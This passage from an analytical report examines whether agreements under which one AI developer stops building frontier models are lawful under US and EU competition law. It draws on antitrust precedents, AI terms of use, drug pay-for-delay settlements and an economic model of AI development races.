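The Supreme Court's *Palmer v. BRG of Georgia* (1990) shows that a deal can be unlawful even if it includes a genuine licence. BRG and Harcourt Brace Jovanovich (HBJ) had competed to prepare law graduates in Georgia for the bar exam. In 1980 HBJ gave BRG an exclusive licence to use its course materials and brand in Georgia. HBJ promised not to compete there, and BRG promised not to compete with HBJ anywhere else. HBJ received $100 for each student, plus 40% of revenue above $350. The course price soon rose from $150 to more than $400.

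The Supreme Court held that the agreement was unlawful on its face. Neither promise was needed for the licence, because BRG could have taught from HBJ's materials while HBJ kept teaching in Georgia, and BRG's promise to stay out of other states had nothing to do with a licence for Georgia. The Court also held that firms can divide markets illegally even if they have never competed in the places they give up. A company that has never sold a frontier model therefore can't defend a no-build agreement just by saying it was not yet in the market.

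### Who has to prove what

The answers may depend on who has to give them and how early in a lawsuit. Judge Easterbrook (2023) returned to the subject in *Leinani Deslandes v. McDonald's USA LLC*, 38 years after *Polk Bros.* McDonald's used to make each franchise operator promise not to hire anyone from another McDonald's restaurant until six months after that person had left. Two workers sued, saying this had kept them out of better-paid jobs.

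The workers' claim failed under the rule of reason because they had not alleged that McDonald's had power over the market for restaurant staff. They would have struggled to show it, since there were 517 quick-service restaurants within ten miles of one plaintiff's home. They could therefore win only if the per se rule applied. The trial judge had ruled that it didn't, because the clause was part of franchise agreements and each new restaurant adds to the total amount of food sold.

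The appeals court disagreed and sent the case back. A clause is not ancillary just because it appears in the same contract as something useful. Easterbrook described two possible purposes for the ban on poaching. If a restaurant pays to train its staff, a second restaurant could skip the training and hire them away with higher wages, so the ban might protect the first restaurant's investment. But if the workers had in effect paid for their own training by accepting low wages, the ban would stop them from earning that money back, and it would raise profits without raising output.

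Even if the ban protected a restaurant's spending on training, that would justify it only until the restaurant had recovered the money. Easterbrook asked why the ban lasted for a worker's whole employment plus six months, and why it stopped a restaurant in North Dakota from hiring someone in North Carolina when the market for restaurant jobs is local.

The court held that ancillarity is a defence, so plaintiffs do not have to disprove it in their complaint. Judge Kenneth Ripple's concurring opinion adds that the defendants bear the burden of establishing it. He also suggests that a court can reject the defence without a lengthy economic analysis if the restraint is plainly too broad or lasts too long.

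Sweat argues that *Deslandes* contradicts *Polk Bros.* and leaves businesses unsure whether they can rely on the defence. The two are in tension, because under *Polk Bros.* a case goes to the rule of reason if the restraint "arguably" promoted productivity, whereas Ripple would have the defendants establish that it was reasonably necessary. But *Deslandes* cites *Polk Bros.* with approval and does not hold that a restraint proven to be ancillary is illegal per se. The decision is better understood as refusing to accept, at the start of the case, the defendants' unproven claim that the restraint was ancillary.

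California Crane School lost its case against Apple and Google before it could demand documents, because it could not point to a promise not to compete. A plaintiff challenging a written no-build agreement would probably get past that stage if it could also show that the firms were potential competitors. In a court that follows *Deslandes*, the firms would then have to show why they needed the agreement, and their own emails would be in evidence.

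The ruling would also help such a plaintiff because Easterbrook rejected the idea that cheaper burgers could justify lower wages. He reasoned that antitrust law protects competition in both the product and labor markets. By the same reasoning, better office software might not excuse a deal that left businesses with fewer suppliers of frontier models.

### The European test

The European version of the test is harder to pass. In *Remia* (1985), the seller of a Dutch sauce business had promised not to compete for ten years. The Court of Justice upheld the European Commission's decision that four years was enough. Such a promise can fall outside the Article 101 prohibition only if the sale needs it and its scope and duration are strictly limited. In *MasterCard* (2014), a case about fees that banks charged each other on card payments, the court held that firms must show that a restriction is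 more than convenient.

The European Commission's *Guidelines on the application of Article 101* to technology licences (2026) restate that regulators should ask whether the cooperation would be impossible without the restriction, not just more difficult or less profitable. The restriction must also be proportionate to the cooperation's aims.

If a promise not to compete made OpenAI willing to share twice as much research with a partner, an American court might call the promise reasonably necessary. A European court could find it unnecessary because OpenAI would have shared some research without it. But failing the European test is less serious, because the firms can still try to show that the restriction qualifies for an exemption under Article 101(3).

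### Bans on a partner's own research

The Commission's exemption for vertical agreements is one of several regulations known as block exemptions. Two others, for technology licences and joint research, are relevant to no-build agreements. Both list "hardcore" restrictions, which include some bans on a party's own research. If an agreement contains any hardcore restriction, the whole agreement loses its exemption, however small the firms are.

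The European Commission's exemption for technology licences expired on 30 April 2026. Its replacement, *Commission Regulation (EU) 2026/877* (2026), took effect the next day and will last until April 2038. Agreements already in force that met the old conditions stay protected until 30 April 2027. The new regulation covers licences between competitors with a combined market share of up to 20%, and between firms that do not compete if neither has more than 30%.

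If the two firms compete, a ban on either one's research and development, even research unrelated to the licence, is a hardcore restriction unless the ban is indispensable to keep the licensed know-how from reaching third parties. The guidelines give the example of a licence that names the employees who will learn the know-how, where it may be enough to keep only those employees out of research with third parties.

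If the firms do not compete, the ban loses the exemption but the rest of the agreement keeps it. The Commission then assesses the ban separately. According to the guidelines, a ban is unlikely to be acceptable if few technologies are available or the firm is an important potential source of innovation, especially if it has the assets and skills to do the research. A large technology company with its own data centres and AI researchers fits that description well, even if it has no frontier model yet. The law firm VBB (2026) reports that the new rules broaden the European definition of a potential competitor, so more licences will face the stricter list.

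The guidelines are more lenient about a customer's promise not to use a third party's technology, because the Commission reasons that such a promise usually doesn't weaken the customer's incentive to develop its own technology. Asking a customer to avoid a rival's models could therefore carry less legal risk for a licensor than asking it not to build its own models.

EU competition law leaves more room for a pause during joint research. *Commission Regulation (EU) 2023/1066* (2023) exempts agreements between firms that research together, or in which one pays for the other's research. Competitors qualify only if their combined market share is no more than 25% (Gavin, *New Block Exemption For R&D Agreements*, 2023). The regulation's list of hardcore restrictions includes bans on a party's own research in an unconnected field, or in the same field after the project ends, but not bans on rival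 research in the same field during the project. Two developers could therefore agree that one will suspend its own frontier work during a real joint project. Both must have full access to the final results, including for their own further research.

The leading developers could rarely use these exemptions, because their market shares are probably too high. Their agreements would need individual assessment, and for that the lists are a good guide to what the Commission objects to.

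### Three of the invented deals

In variant 1, B promises not to train a model above a compute cap for ten years and gets ordinary paid access to A's models. This probably fails the first question, because buying a service that A sells to everyone is not much of a joint project. Even if a court treated the sale as the project, A would have to explain why it needs a promise from B when it sells to other customers without one. A gives B nothing that would help it train a rival model, except perhaps its models' outputs, and A could simply forbid B to train on those.

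The cap also lasts far longer than any model stays at the frontier, and it gets tighter as frontier models use more compute. If B is a potential competitor, a US court could reasonably call the cap a naked restraint and apply the per se rule. A European court could find a restriction by object because the agreement limits technical development, and A and B would have trouble showing that the promise was indispensable to selling access. If B has no realistic prospect of building a frontier model, the promise does little harm, but A would have had little reason to ask for it.

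Variant 2 is much easier to defend. A gives B its model weights and research results, and B promises not to develop frontier models while the sharing lasts and for a year afterwards. A judge would ask what the sharing was for. If B was, for example, adapting A's model for hospitals or contributing its own research, the firms would have a real project. A would also have a good reason to want the promise, because B's engineers can't unlearn A's methods.

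The weakness of variant 2 is that the promise covers models B could have built from its own ideas. A would reply that nobody can tell whose ideas went into a model, so a promise not to use A's research would be impossible to check. This argument is reasonable, and a US court would probably find it strong enough to apply the rule of reason. The extra year is defensible if A can show that its research keeps its value for about that long. In *Deslandes*, McDonald's had not tied the length of its ban to any such estimate.

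Variant 2 would be harder to defend in Europe. If the agreement is a technology licence between competitors, the ban on B's research is a hardcore restriction. If it is joint research, the ban is acceptable during the project, but the extra year is a hardcore restriction. A and B could improve their chances by replacing the ban with an agreement that B's employees who have seen A's research will not work on B's own frontier models. That is stricter than the Commission's example about designated employees, but much narrower than closing B's whole programme.

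In variant 3, B promises nothing, so there is no restraint to test. But if A had asked B to close its training programme in return for a discount, the arrangement would be as hard to defend as variant 1.

### Microsoft's old cap

The restriction Microsoft accepted before October 2025 is harder to judge, because it was part of a real project but may have covered far more than the project required. On the broader reading of the contract, Microsoft could not pursue AGI by itself until 2030 or train models above a certain size, even using ideas that did not come from OpenAI.

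The argument for the cap starts from the fact that Microsoft supplied money and data centres while OpenAI supplied research and models. Together they sold products that neither could have sold alone in 2019. OpenAI was a small organisation giving its secrets to one of the largest software companies in the world, and it could not take them back once Microsoft knew them. In another context, the Commission's guidelines address this problem by being more lenient about some clauses that protect know-how, because a licensor may be unable to recover it after disclosure.

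A cap on training compute is also easier to check than a promise not to use OpenAI's research, which could have led to a dispute over every large model Microsoft trained. Without the cap, OpenAI might have shared less, or refused to license its models to Microsoft at all. Easterbrook's example of a lawful restraint in *Deslandes* is a law partnership, whose members promise not to take clients for themselves because the firm competes better if they all work for it. OpenAI could describe its arrangement with Microsoft in similar terms.

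The main evidence against the cap is that the companies replaced it in October 2025 with a limit that applied only if Microsoft used OpenAI's intellectual property to develop AGI, and they kept working together. The European test requires showing that the partnership would have been impossible without the broad cap, which is hard to argue if it could continue with the narrow limit. OpenAI could reply that it was far stronger by 2025 and had less to fear, so a limit that was enough then might not have been enough in 2019.

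OpenAI also had other ways to protect itself. It reportedly withheld some techniques from Microsoft's teams, which weakens its claim that it needed the cap to share safely. Nobody has explained why the research should be protected until 2030. Methods from 2019 had little commercial value by 2025, although OpenAI kept sharing newer ones. A plaintiff would say that the cap protected OpenAI from competition by Microsoft, and that the shared research was a pretext.

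The cap may have needed no special defence in 2019, when Microsoft was barely a potential competitor, but the case against it was stronger by the time the companies rewrote their contract in 2023. Under *Polk Bros.*, judges assess a restraint as of when the firms adopted it. That would protect a deal that was reasonable in 2019, but a plaintiff could argue that the companies adopted the cap again each time they renewed it. Under a similar European rule for licences, firms that become competitors after signing keep the more lenient treatment given to non-competitors until they materially change the agreement.

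The antitrust lawyer Rishi Satia gave PYMNTS the same warning about AI partnerships in general, saying that the risky restraints are often those that were defensible when the venture began and that nobody reviewed afterwards. On the broad reading, the cap looks like an example. An American court would probably still have applied the rule of reason to it because the real collaboration was so large, but OpenAI and Microsoft would have struggled to defend its breadth after 2023. It would probably have failed the European test, and the companies would have needed an exemption under Article 101(3).

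The narrower threshold of October 2025 is much safer. It resembles Taft's example of a buyer who promises not to use the purchased property against the seller, and it leaves Microsoft free to train models of any size with its own technology. The Commission's licensing rules draw nearly the same line, because they protect a licensee's use of its own technology as long as it does not use the licensor's. If the companies described their deal as joint research, however, the threshold would fit less well, because the joint research exemption requires each party to be able to use the results for further research. OpenAI also announced no fixed end date for the threshold, which could have lasted a very long time if nobody declared AGI.

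### Terms that forbid customers to build competing models

Ordinary customers also accept limits on competition, usually by clicking a button. Newman and Sawicki (2026), in *The Terms and Conditions of Generative AI*, studied 86 generative AI tools and found that all had terms and conditions, most of which let the provider change them at any time. A developer with such terms could add or widen a ban on competing without negotiating with anyone.

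*The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions* (Henderson and Lemley, 2025) describes terms that stop actual or potential competitors from using a model's output to train a new model. Many developers already have such terms. Several companies tell customers that they own the model's output but may not use it to compete. *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* (Reuters, November 2026) reports that the terms of OpenAI and Anthropic restrict customers from building competitors by training on their models' output.

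A ban on using the service to develop any competing product goes further than a ban on training with a model's output. A company that trained a competing model entirely on its own data could break the broader ban by asking the developer's coding assistant to fix a bug in its training software. Applied strictly, that ban would in effect make anyone who wanted to remain a customer promise not to build a competing product.

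Henderson and Lemley doubt that developers could enforce either kind of term in court, mainly because developers may not own what they are trying to control. Copyright probably does not protect most model outputs, and it may not protect model weights either, since a court could see them as purely functional. A developer might sue for breach of contract instead, but federal copyright law overrides some state-law claims that would give a company similar control over material that copyright does not protect. Which claims it overrides depends partly on which appeals court hears the case. Laws against hacking and breaking digital locks offer only limited help.

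They expect terms that bar competition to fare even worse in court than terms that bar harmful uses, such as spreading disinformation. When they wrote in 2025, no developer had sought damages or an injunction for a breach of its terms, although some had suspended accounts. The lack of lawsuits is only weak evidence that the terms are unenforceable. Developers may have expected to lose, but they may also have found suspending accounts quicker and cheaper than suing.

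An older software case suggests that a developer could even lose other rights by imposing a broad ban. In *Lasercomb America v. Reynolds* (1990), Lasercomb sold software for designing the steel dies that cut cardboard into boxes. Its standard licence forbade customers to develop any die-making software during the licence's 99-year term and for one year afterwards. A manufacturer, Holiday Steel, copied Lasercomb's program and sold it as its own. The federal appeals court for the Fourth Circuit accepted that Holiday Steel had copied the program but refused to enforce the copyright, because Lasercomb had misused it by trying to control ideas that copyright doesn't cover. The court refused even though Holiday Steel had not signed the standard licence, and it did not require proof that the clause broke antitrust law.

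The loss was temporary, since a copyright owner can recover its rights by giving up the misuse. But a developer that puts a broad ban in its licences risks being unable to act against people who copy its code, including people who never agreed to the ban. The risk would be greatest in a deal like variant 2, where A might license valuable software along with its weights. It is smaller for a developer that sells only access through an interface, which also has little copyright in its model's outputs to lose if Henderson and Lemley are right.

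The developers reply that these terms are meant to stop distillation, which is training one model on another's outputs. Distillation lets a rival acquire some of a model's abilities without paying for the research behind it. This is the free-riding argument from *Rothery*, and it is a good one. Henderson and Lemley accept that researchers can distil or "steal" a model fairly easily if they have any access to it, and that developers have few technical ways to prevent it.

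Henderson and Lemley also point out that the developers trained their own models on material from the internet, mostly without permission, and now want to stop others from doing the same to them. That makes the developers less sympathetic, but it doesn't rebut the argument about incentives. If anyone could cheaply copy a new model through its public interface, developers would have less reason to offer one.

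The free-riding argument supports a ban on training with a developer's outputs much better than it supports a ban on building competing models, because a customer who trains on its own data is not free-riding on anyone. Under the four questions, a narrow ban on distillation would probably pass in the US, since it is subordinate to the sale of access and limited to the problem it addresses. To justify a broad ban, the developer would have to explain why selling access requires its customers to stay out of its business, which is the question variant 1 fails.

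A customer that accepts a broad ban usually gives up nothing, because it was never going to train a frontier model. The effect would be larger if all the leading developers used the same term. A company that wanted to build its own model would then have to work without any of the best coding assistants, while its established rivals used theirs every day. European licensing rules address this kind of accumulation by letting the Commission withdraw the exemption for a particular restriction if similar agreements cover more than half of a market. However, the rules would not apply directly to the sale of access through an interface.

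Customers may rarely be able to challenge these terms in an American court. About half of the terms that Newman and Sawicki studied send disputes to private arbitration, and 47% stop customers from suing as a group. Many of the arbitration clauses exempt intellectual property disputes. A developer could therefore sue an alleged distiller in court over intellectual property, while a customer who thought these terms broke antitrust law would have to argue that alone in private arbitration.

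## What drug patent settlements and licences show about paying a rival to stay out

Drug companies have paid rivals to stay out of their markets often enough that American and European courts have developed rules about it. Some paid with licences, supply contracts or promises of their own instead of cash. The cases are therefore a useful guide to no-build agreements.

### Why both firms gain

Suppose a company sells a medicine with no close substitutes and makes a profit of 100 a year. If a second company starts selling a copy, the price falls and each makes 35. Together they make 70, and the other 30 goes to buyers through lower prices. Buyers gain a little more than 30, because some people who couldn't afford the medicine before can now buy it.

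The first company would earn more by paying the second 50 a year to stay out of the market. Each would then get 50 instead of 35. Any payment between 35 and 65 leaves both companies better off, while buyers go on paying the monopoly price.

Paying can make sense even if the second company might never have entered. Suppose the first company has a patent that a court is 40% likely to strike down. If they go to court, the first company would make 74 a year on average (60% of 100 plus 40% of 35) and the second would make 14. Both do better if the first pays the second 20 a year to stay out. The first company would pay up to 26, which is 40% of the 65 it would lose if the copy reached the market.

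The size of the payment therefore indicates how likely the payer thinks it is to lose its monopoly. Ignoring legal costs, a company that pays 26 must think the chance is at least 40%.

Paying rivals to stay out stops being profitable if many could enter. Each would want at least the 35 it could make as the only entrant, so paying three would cost at least 105, more than the monopoly earns.

### Payments in cash

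A generic drug is a copy of a brand-name medicine with the same active ingredient. In the United States, the Hatch-Waxman Act of 1984 lets a generic maker challenge the brand's patent before selling anything. The patent holder often sues, and the two sides often settle. In most lawsuits the defendant pays to settle, but a generic maker that has sold nothing owes no damages. If money changes hands, it is usually a "reverse payment" from the patent holder to the generic maker, which agrees to stay off the market.

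The leading American case is the Supreme Court's *Federal Trade Commission v. Actavis, Inc.* (2013). Solvay sold AndroGel, a testosterone gel, and sued two companies that wanted to sell generic versions. In 2006 they settled, along with a third company that was sharing the legal costs. Actavis agreed not to sell its version until August 2015, 65 months before Solvay's patent expired, and the others made similar promises. Solvay agreed to pay $12 million to Paddock, $60 million to Par, and an estimated $19 million to $30 million a year for nine years to Actavis.

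The companies described the money as payment for services, such as promoting AndroGel to doctors. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) alleged that the services had little value and that Solvay was really paying for the delay.

A federal appeals court had thrown out the FTC's case, reasoning that a valid patent would have kept the generics out until it expired, so a settlement that let them in earlier could not restrict competition further. The Supreme Court reversed that decision by five votes to three, because nobody knew whether the patent was valid. The majority gave an example much like the one above, in which a patent brings in an extra $50 million a year and has ten years left, for a total of $500 million. Buyers save most of that money if the challenger wins, but if the patent holder pays the challenger to give up, the two companies can split it.

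Under *Actavis*, a reverse payment can break the law if it is "large and unjustified". The companies can defend it by showing that it roughly matched the legal costs they saved or was a fair price for real services. If a large payment is unexplained, a court may infer that the patent holder doubted its own patent. The majority called the size of the payment a "workable surrogate" for the patent's weakness, so judges can avoid trying the patent's validity within the antitrust case. The Court told lower courts to apply the rule of reason, rejecting the FTC's argument that all such payments should be presumed illegal.

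Chief Justice John Roberts, dissenting, argued that a patent owner is exempt from antitrust law while acting within the patent's scope. He also warned that the ruling would discourage companies from settling. FTC counts do not support that fear. Settlements with a possible payment for delay fell from 40 in fiscal year 2012 to 21 in fiscal year 2014, while total settlements rose from 140 to 160. Companies could still settle by agreeing on an earlier entry date with no payment.

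In a 2010 staff study, the FTC found that settlements with a payment kept generics off the market for nearly 17 months longer, on average, than settlements without one, and estimated that these deals cost American consumers $3.5 billion a year. The two groups of settlements may have differed in other ways. But if the Supreme Court was right that companies with weak patents have the most reason to pay, generics in the first group would have arrived especially early without the payments, and 17 months may understate the delay.

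### Payments without cash

After *Actavis*, drug companies argued that only cash counted as a payment. The Third Circuit, a federal appeals court, rejected this argument in *King Drug Company of Florence, Inc. v. SmithKline Beecham Corporation* (2015).

Teva had challenged GlaxoSmithKline's patent on Lamictal, a drug for epilepsy and bipolar disorder, and a judge had ruled the patent's main claim invalid. The companies then settled, agreeing that Teva could start selling chewable tablets early but had to wait to sell ordinary ones. According to Justia's *King Drug Co. of Florence v. Smithkline Beecham Corp* (2015), the market for chewable tablets was allegedly worth $50 million a year and the market for ordinary ones $2 billion.

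GlaxoSmithKline also promised not to sell an "authorised generic", which is the brand company's own drug sold without the brand name at a lower price. Under the Hatch-Waxman Act, the first company to challenge a patent gets 180 days in which no other generic maker can compete with it, but the brand company can still sell its own generic then. The promise gave Teva the generic market to itself for those six months.

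The Third Circuit held that GlaxoSmithKline's promise to Teva not to sell its own generic version of Lamictal was "likely to present the same type of problems as reverse payments of cash", in a passage quoted in IPWatchdog's *Third Circuit Lamictal Ruling* (2015). GlaxoSmithKline gave up the money it would have made from that generic, and Teva gained at least some of it because it faced no competition on price. In effect, each company agreed not to compete in return for the same promise from the other. The drug's buyers could therefore continue their case, and the Supreme Court declined to review the ruling in 2016.

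### Europe: when a licence is the payment

European courts treat most such settlements more severely, as restrictions by object, so regulators do not have to prove that prices would have fallen. In 2013 the European Commission fined Lundbeck, which made the antidepressant citalopram, €93.8 million for paying several generic makers to stay out of the market. Lundbeck had also bought some of their pills to destroy them. The EU's highest court, the CJEU, upheld the decision in 2021.

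The CJEU set out its test for illegal patent settlements in *Generics (UK)*, the case about GlaxoSmithKline's paroxetine. Britain's competition authority, the CMA, had fined the companies involved £45 million. *The One that Almost Got Away* (Huijts, 2024) lists the elements of an illegal settlement: the companies are at least potential competitors, the patent holder transfers something of value, and the generic maker delays its entry in return.

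The companies can try to show that the transfer was compensation for legal costs or for goods and services that the generic maker really supplied. If they can't, the CJEU considers whether the transfer has any explanation other than a shared wish to avoid competing. The gain must also be large enough to persuade the generic maker to stay out, but it doesn't have to exceed the profit the generic maker would have made if it had won in court. In the example above, that profit was 35, so a payment of 20 could be enough.

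The case that matters most for AI concerns Krka, a Slovenian generic maker, and Servier, the French company that developed the blood pressure drug perindopril. Krka was already selling its version in several central and eastern European countries, including Hungary and Poland, and was preparing to launch in France, the Netherlands and the United Kingdom. In October 2006 the companies settled their patent disputes. Krka agreed to stop challenging Servier's patent and not to sell an infringing version wherever the patent was in force. Servier licensed Krka to sell in seven countries for a royalty of 3% of sales.

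So the money went from the challenger to the patent holder. In 2018 the EU's General Court, which hears such cases first, overturned the Commission's decision against Krka. It held that the Commission had to prove the royalty was abnormally low, because otherwise the licence was an ordinary deal at a market price.

The Court of Justice of the European Union's *Judgment of the Court (First Chamber)* (2024) rejected that reasoning. Whatever the royalty, Krka had agreed to stay out of western Europe because the licence gave it safe access to the seven countries it cared about most. The Court held that the General Court should have considered whether that access was valuable enough to persuade Krka to stay out of western Europe. The Commission had estimated that Servier gave up more than €25 million in profit by granting the licence. The Court also held that companies can't avoid the prohibition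 by choosing a particular form of contract.

One objection is that the licence may have increased competition in the seven countries, because Krka could now sell there without the risk of a lawsuit. Krka's position was also weaker than before, since the European Patent Office had upheld the patent in July 2006 and an English court had temporarily barred Krka's sales in October. English judges did not declare the patent invalid until 2007, and the European Patent Office did not revoke it until 2009. On this view, a court should weigh the gains in some countries against the losses in others. But different people gain and lose, and cheaper pills in Hungary do not help patients in France.

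Servier also paid Krka €30 million for two patent applications in January 2007, a payment the Commission regarded as Krka's share of the profits from dividing the market. The Court of Justice of the European Union ruled finally against the companies on the settlement and the licence but sent the €30 million deal back to the General Court (CJEU press release, *The Court of Justice rules on the existence of agreements*, 2024). Krka (2025) announced that it had settled its dispute, but Servier was still fighting its fines in October 2025 (Hirst, *Servier and EU antitrust watchdog clash in court over 2014 fine*, 2025).

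The CJEU returned to side deals in a 2025 case about modafinil, a drug for sleep disorders. Teva had agreed to delay its generic version, and Cephalon, the brand company, had agreed to side deals with Teva on licences, data access, supplies of the active ingredient and distribution. *“Pay-for-delay” Continued* (Fountoukakos, 2025) explains that the court approved of assessing all the contracts together. The judges could consider whether the companies would have signed the side deals on similar terms without Teva's promise to stay out. The court left the Commission's fines of €60.5 million in place.

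### Licences that bury a product

The settlements above delayed copies of existing drugs. A company can also pay for control of a new drug that might compete with its own, and then fail to develop it.

Questcor sold Acthar, a hormone drug that treats infantile spasms, a severe form of epilepsy in babies. Acthar had no close rival in the United States, and its price rose from $40 a vial in 2001 to more than $34,000. Novartis sold a synthetic version, Synacthen, in Europe and elsewhere. When Novartis put the American rights up for sale, three other companies planned to sell Synacthen in the United States, but Questcor outbid them in 2013. The FTC alleged that Questcor had only vague plans to develop the drug and bought the rights to keep them from a competitor.

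Questcor's successor, Mallinckrodt, settled the case in 2017, paying $100 million and agreeing to license Synacthen to another company for two conditions, including infantile spasms. American regulators had not approved Synacthen when Questcor bought the rights, and might never have done so. The FTC acted because a real chance of competition had disappeared. A regulator would have to make a similar argument about an AI model that B never trained, but no judge ruled on the FTC's argument because the case settled.

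In December 2023 the FTC challenged a licence that would have given Sanofi exclusive rights to a pill for Pompe disease, a rare muscle disorder, that the small company Maze Therapeutics was testing. Sanofi dominated treatment of the disease with drugs that required regular infusions, so a pill could have taken many of its customers. The FTC argued that the deal would remove a threat to a monopoly, and Sanofi abandoned it. The following year Maze licensed the pill to Shionogi, a Japanese company that did not sell a Pompe drug, for $150 million up front. The pill's development continued despite the challenge, although small companies with fewer interested buyers might do worse after a similar one.

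In *Killer Acquisitions* (2021), Colleen Cunningham, Florian Ederer and Song Ma tracked more than 16,000 drug projects to estimate how often companies buy a project in order to stop it. After buying a developer, larger companies were about 23% less likely to continue a project if it overlapped with a drug they already had, meaning that the two drugs treated the same kind of condition and worked in the same way.

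The economists then assumed that buyers killed some of the overlapping projects outright and treated the rest like any other. If so, buyers would have to kill about 23% of the overlapping projects to produce the gap. Slightly under a quarter of all acquisitions overlapped, so killer acquisitions would make up about 5.3% of the total. Other versions of the calculation gave shares as high as 7.4%.

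Buyers may have dropped some overlapping projects for innocent reasons, such as the drug being no better than the one they had. But the gap was largest where the buyer faced little competition and its own patent had many years left, which is where a new rival would cost it most. That pattern is hard to explain if the dropped drugs were just worse. The study also shows that fewer than one in ten acquisitions were made to shut down a competing drug, so a ban on all acquisitions would mostly block harmless ones.

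### Licences that get more built

Most drug licences are meant to bring a drug to market, not to keep a rival out. A small company discovers a promising compound but has no sales force and can't afford the large trials that regulators require. A bigger company takes over the trials and marketing. The small company usually gets an upfront payment, more money if the drug reaches certain stages, and a royalty on sales. It may also promise not to develop a competing compound, and few people object, because without the licence the drug might never reach patients.

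Law360's *Novo Inks $2.6B License For Once-Weekly GLP-1 Pill* reports a typical deal, in which Novo Nordisk agreed to pay the Chinese company Hengrui up to $2.6 billion for the right to market a weight-loss pill. But Novo Nordisk already sells the weight-loss drug Wegovy, so from outside the deal partly resembles Sanofi's. At least part of the price depends on later events, which gives Hengrui a reason to care whether Novo Nordisk develops the pill. Sanofi had also agreed to pay Maze more if its pill succeeded, though, so such terms don't show that a deal is harmless. A stronger safeguard is a clause that returns the drug to the small company if the licensee stops working on it. The number of competing weight-loss drugs also matters, because shelving one product protects a company much less when it already has strong rivals.

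In a no-build agreement, B stops work on its own model and sells products that use A's, without handing its unfinished model over to A. Whether customers are better off therefore depends on what B makes with the access and what its own model would have been. Microsoft's early partnership with OpenAI resembled an ordinary licence, because Microsoft put the models into software that very large numbers of people already used. Once Microsoft had a strong AI team of its own, the loss from holding that team back was closer to the loss from shelving a drug.

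### What carries over to AI

The clearest lesson is that a company can pay a rival to stay out with access instead of cash. A might give B a discount, or model weights that it sells to nobody else. A could also do what GlaxoSmithKline did and promise to limit its own business, for instance by not launching a coding assistant to compete with B's. A court that followed *King Drug* would look at what the benefit was worth to B.

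Access below the market price is a warning sign for the same reason that a large cash payment is. Suppose A charges other customers 100 a year to use its model and charges B 60 for the same service. If A would lose 65 a year if B built its own model, and nothing else explains the discount of 40, then A must think B would be at least 60% likely to succeed. A could try to explain the discount in the ways that *Actavis* allows, but it would have to show that B's very large purchases, or something B provides in return, such as data centres, were worth about 40.

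Charging the ordinary price does not prove that a deal is harmless. Nobody showed that Krka's royalty was too low, but the CJEU still held that the licence might have induced Krka to stay out. A's deal with B is most like Krka's if A refuses to deal with B unless B promises not to build, because B would then receive something valuable that it could not get otherwise, even at full price. Microsoft likewise paid OpenAI, so the direction of payment would not have protected their agreement in Europe.

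The most useful question to ask about an AI contract is the one from the modafinil case, whether A would have offered the same access on similar terms without B's promise. Sometimes A would have a good reason not to, as when it shares research that B could use against it. The companies would then rely on the ancillary restraints test. Huijts points out that the CJEU applied that test to Servier's settlements, though they failed it, so even a restriction by object may qualify as ancillary.

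B can't avoid being treated as a potential competitor just by saying that it never expected to succeed. Servier argued that a generic maker that thought the patent was too strong was not a potential competitor. The CJEU held that a company's opinion of its chances may be relevant to whether it intended to enter the market, but not to whether it was able to. An AI company that could train a frontier model might therefore count as a potential competitor even if its managers doubted that the result would be any good, as long as other evidence showed that they meant to try.

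### Where the comparison fails

Solvay could point to a patent, but no patent decides who may train a frontier model, so A and B would have a weaker defence. The appeals court that ruled for Solvay accepted that antitrust law usually prohibits deals in which a company "pays a potential competitor not to enter the market", and made an exception only because of the patent. Roberts's dissent also depends on the patent. A's trade secrets are a poor replacement, because they don't stop B from discovering the same methods independently. A and B would also usually have no lawsuit to settle, so they couldn't claim to be saving legal costs.

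The lack of a patent also makes the harm harder to measure. A generic maker tells regulators which drug it wants to copy, and both the approval and the patent's expiry have dates. Regulators had approved Actavis's product by the time it settled, so the FTC could estimate a delay of 17 months. A regulator looking at B would have to work from budgets, chip orders and internal plans, and B's training run might have produced a mediocre model. But customers could also lose much more, because a generic can only make an existing drug cheaper, whereas B's model might have been better than A's.

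The worked example assumes that the company paying for the promise has a monopoly. Several companies now train frontier models, so each has less reason to pay B to stay out. Suppose A and two other developers each make 20 a year, and B's entry would leave all four making 14. B would want at least 14 to stay out, but A would gain only 6, so A would lose money by paying B alone. The three together would gain 18, so they could afford to pay B. If A pays for B's promise on its own in such a market, it probably has another reason, such as protecting research it is sharing with B. A regulator should be far more suspicious if several leading developers pay B together.

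This reasoning is weaker if B would have taken most of its customers from A, because A would then lose more than its rivals from B's entry and might find it worth paying alone. Microsoft, for example, could have sold its own models through the same software that carried OpenAI's. The high cost of training also limits how many other companies could take B's place. The Hatch-Waxman Act had a similar effect in the drug cases, since only the first challenger got the 180 days, so later ones had much less to gain.

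The largest difference between the drug cases and frontier AI is who can be hurt. A generic has the same active ingredient as the brand-name drug, so keeping it off the market makes nobody safer, and courts can concentrate on what buyers lose. A frontier model can harm people who never bought it, for example if criminals use it to attack a hospital's computers. If B would have been a careless developer, its promise not to build could protect those people, which might justify higher prices.

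But A would pay to keep out a careful rival as readily as a careless one, and perhaps more readily, since some customers would prefer the careful rival's model. Judges in drug cases use the size of the payment as evidence. Here it would show how much money A expected to lose to B, but not whether the public was safer without B's model.

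## Whether one fewer developer makes the race safer

To justify a no-build agreement on safety grounds, its supporters have to show that other people are safer once B has stopped. Their argument usually runs in three steps:

1. When fewer developers work at the frontier, each one feels less pressure to hurry.
2. A developer under less pressure does more safety work, or waits longer before it builds and releases its next model.
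3. A no-build agreement really takes a developer out of the race.

Almost all the evidence that fewer developers means more safety comes from mathematical models. These show what follows from assumptions about how developers behave, not whether the assumptions are true. Whether an agreement removes a developer depends on money, chips and staff, and the history of Microsoft and OpenAI is directly relevant.

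### A race with two teams or five

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, wrote a model that later work on AI races still cites. Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI, and each can finish sooner by taking fewer precautions. It works like this:

- Each team has a capability, which is a random number between 0 and µ. A high µ means that skill matters much more than cutting corners.
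- Each team chooses a safety level between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety).
- A team's score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score builds AI first. If the winner's safety level is 0.7, it has a 70% chance of success and a 30% chance of causing a disaster.
- Enmity, written e, measures how much a team minds losing. At 0 it doesn't care who succeeds, and at 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.
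- Teams may know nobody's capability, only their own, or everybody's.

Each team chooses the safety level that serves it best, given what the others do. If there are n teams and each knows only its own capability, a team with capability x chooses a safety level of x/(en − e + 1), up to a maximum of 1. If enmity (e) is 0.5, a team with a capability of 0.8 chooses a safety level of 0.53 against one rival and 0.27 against four.

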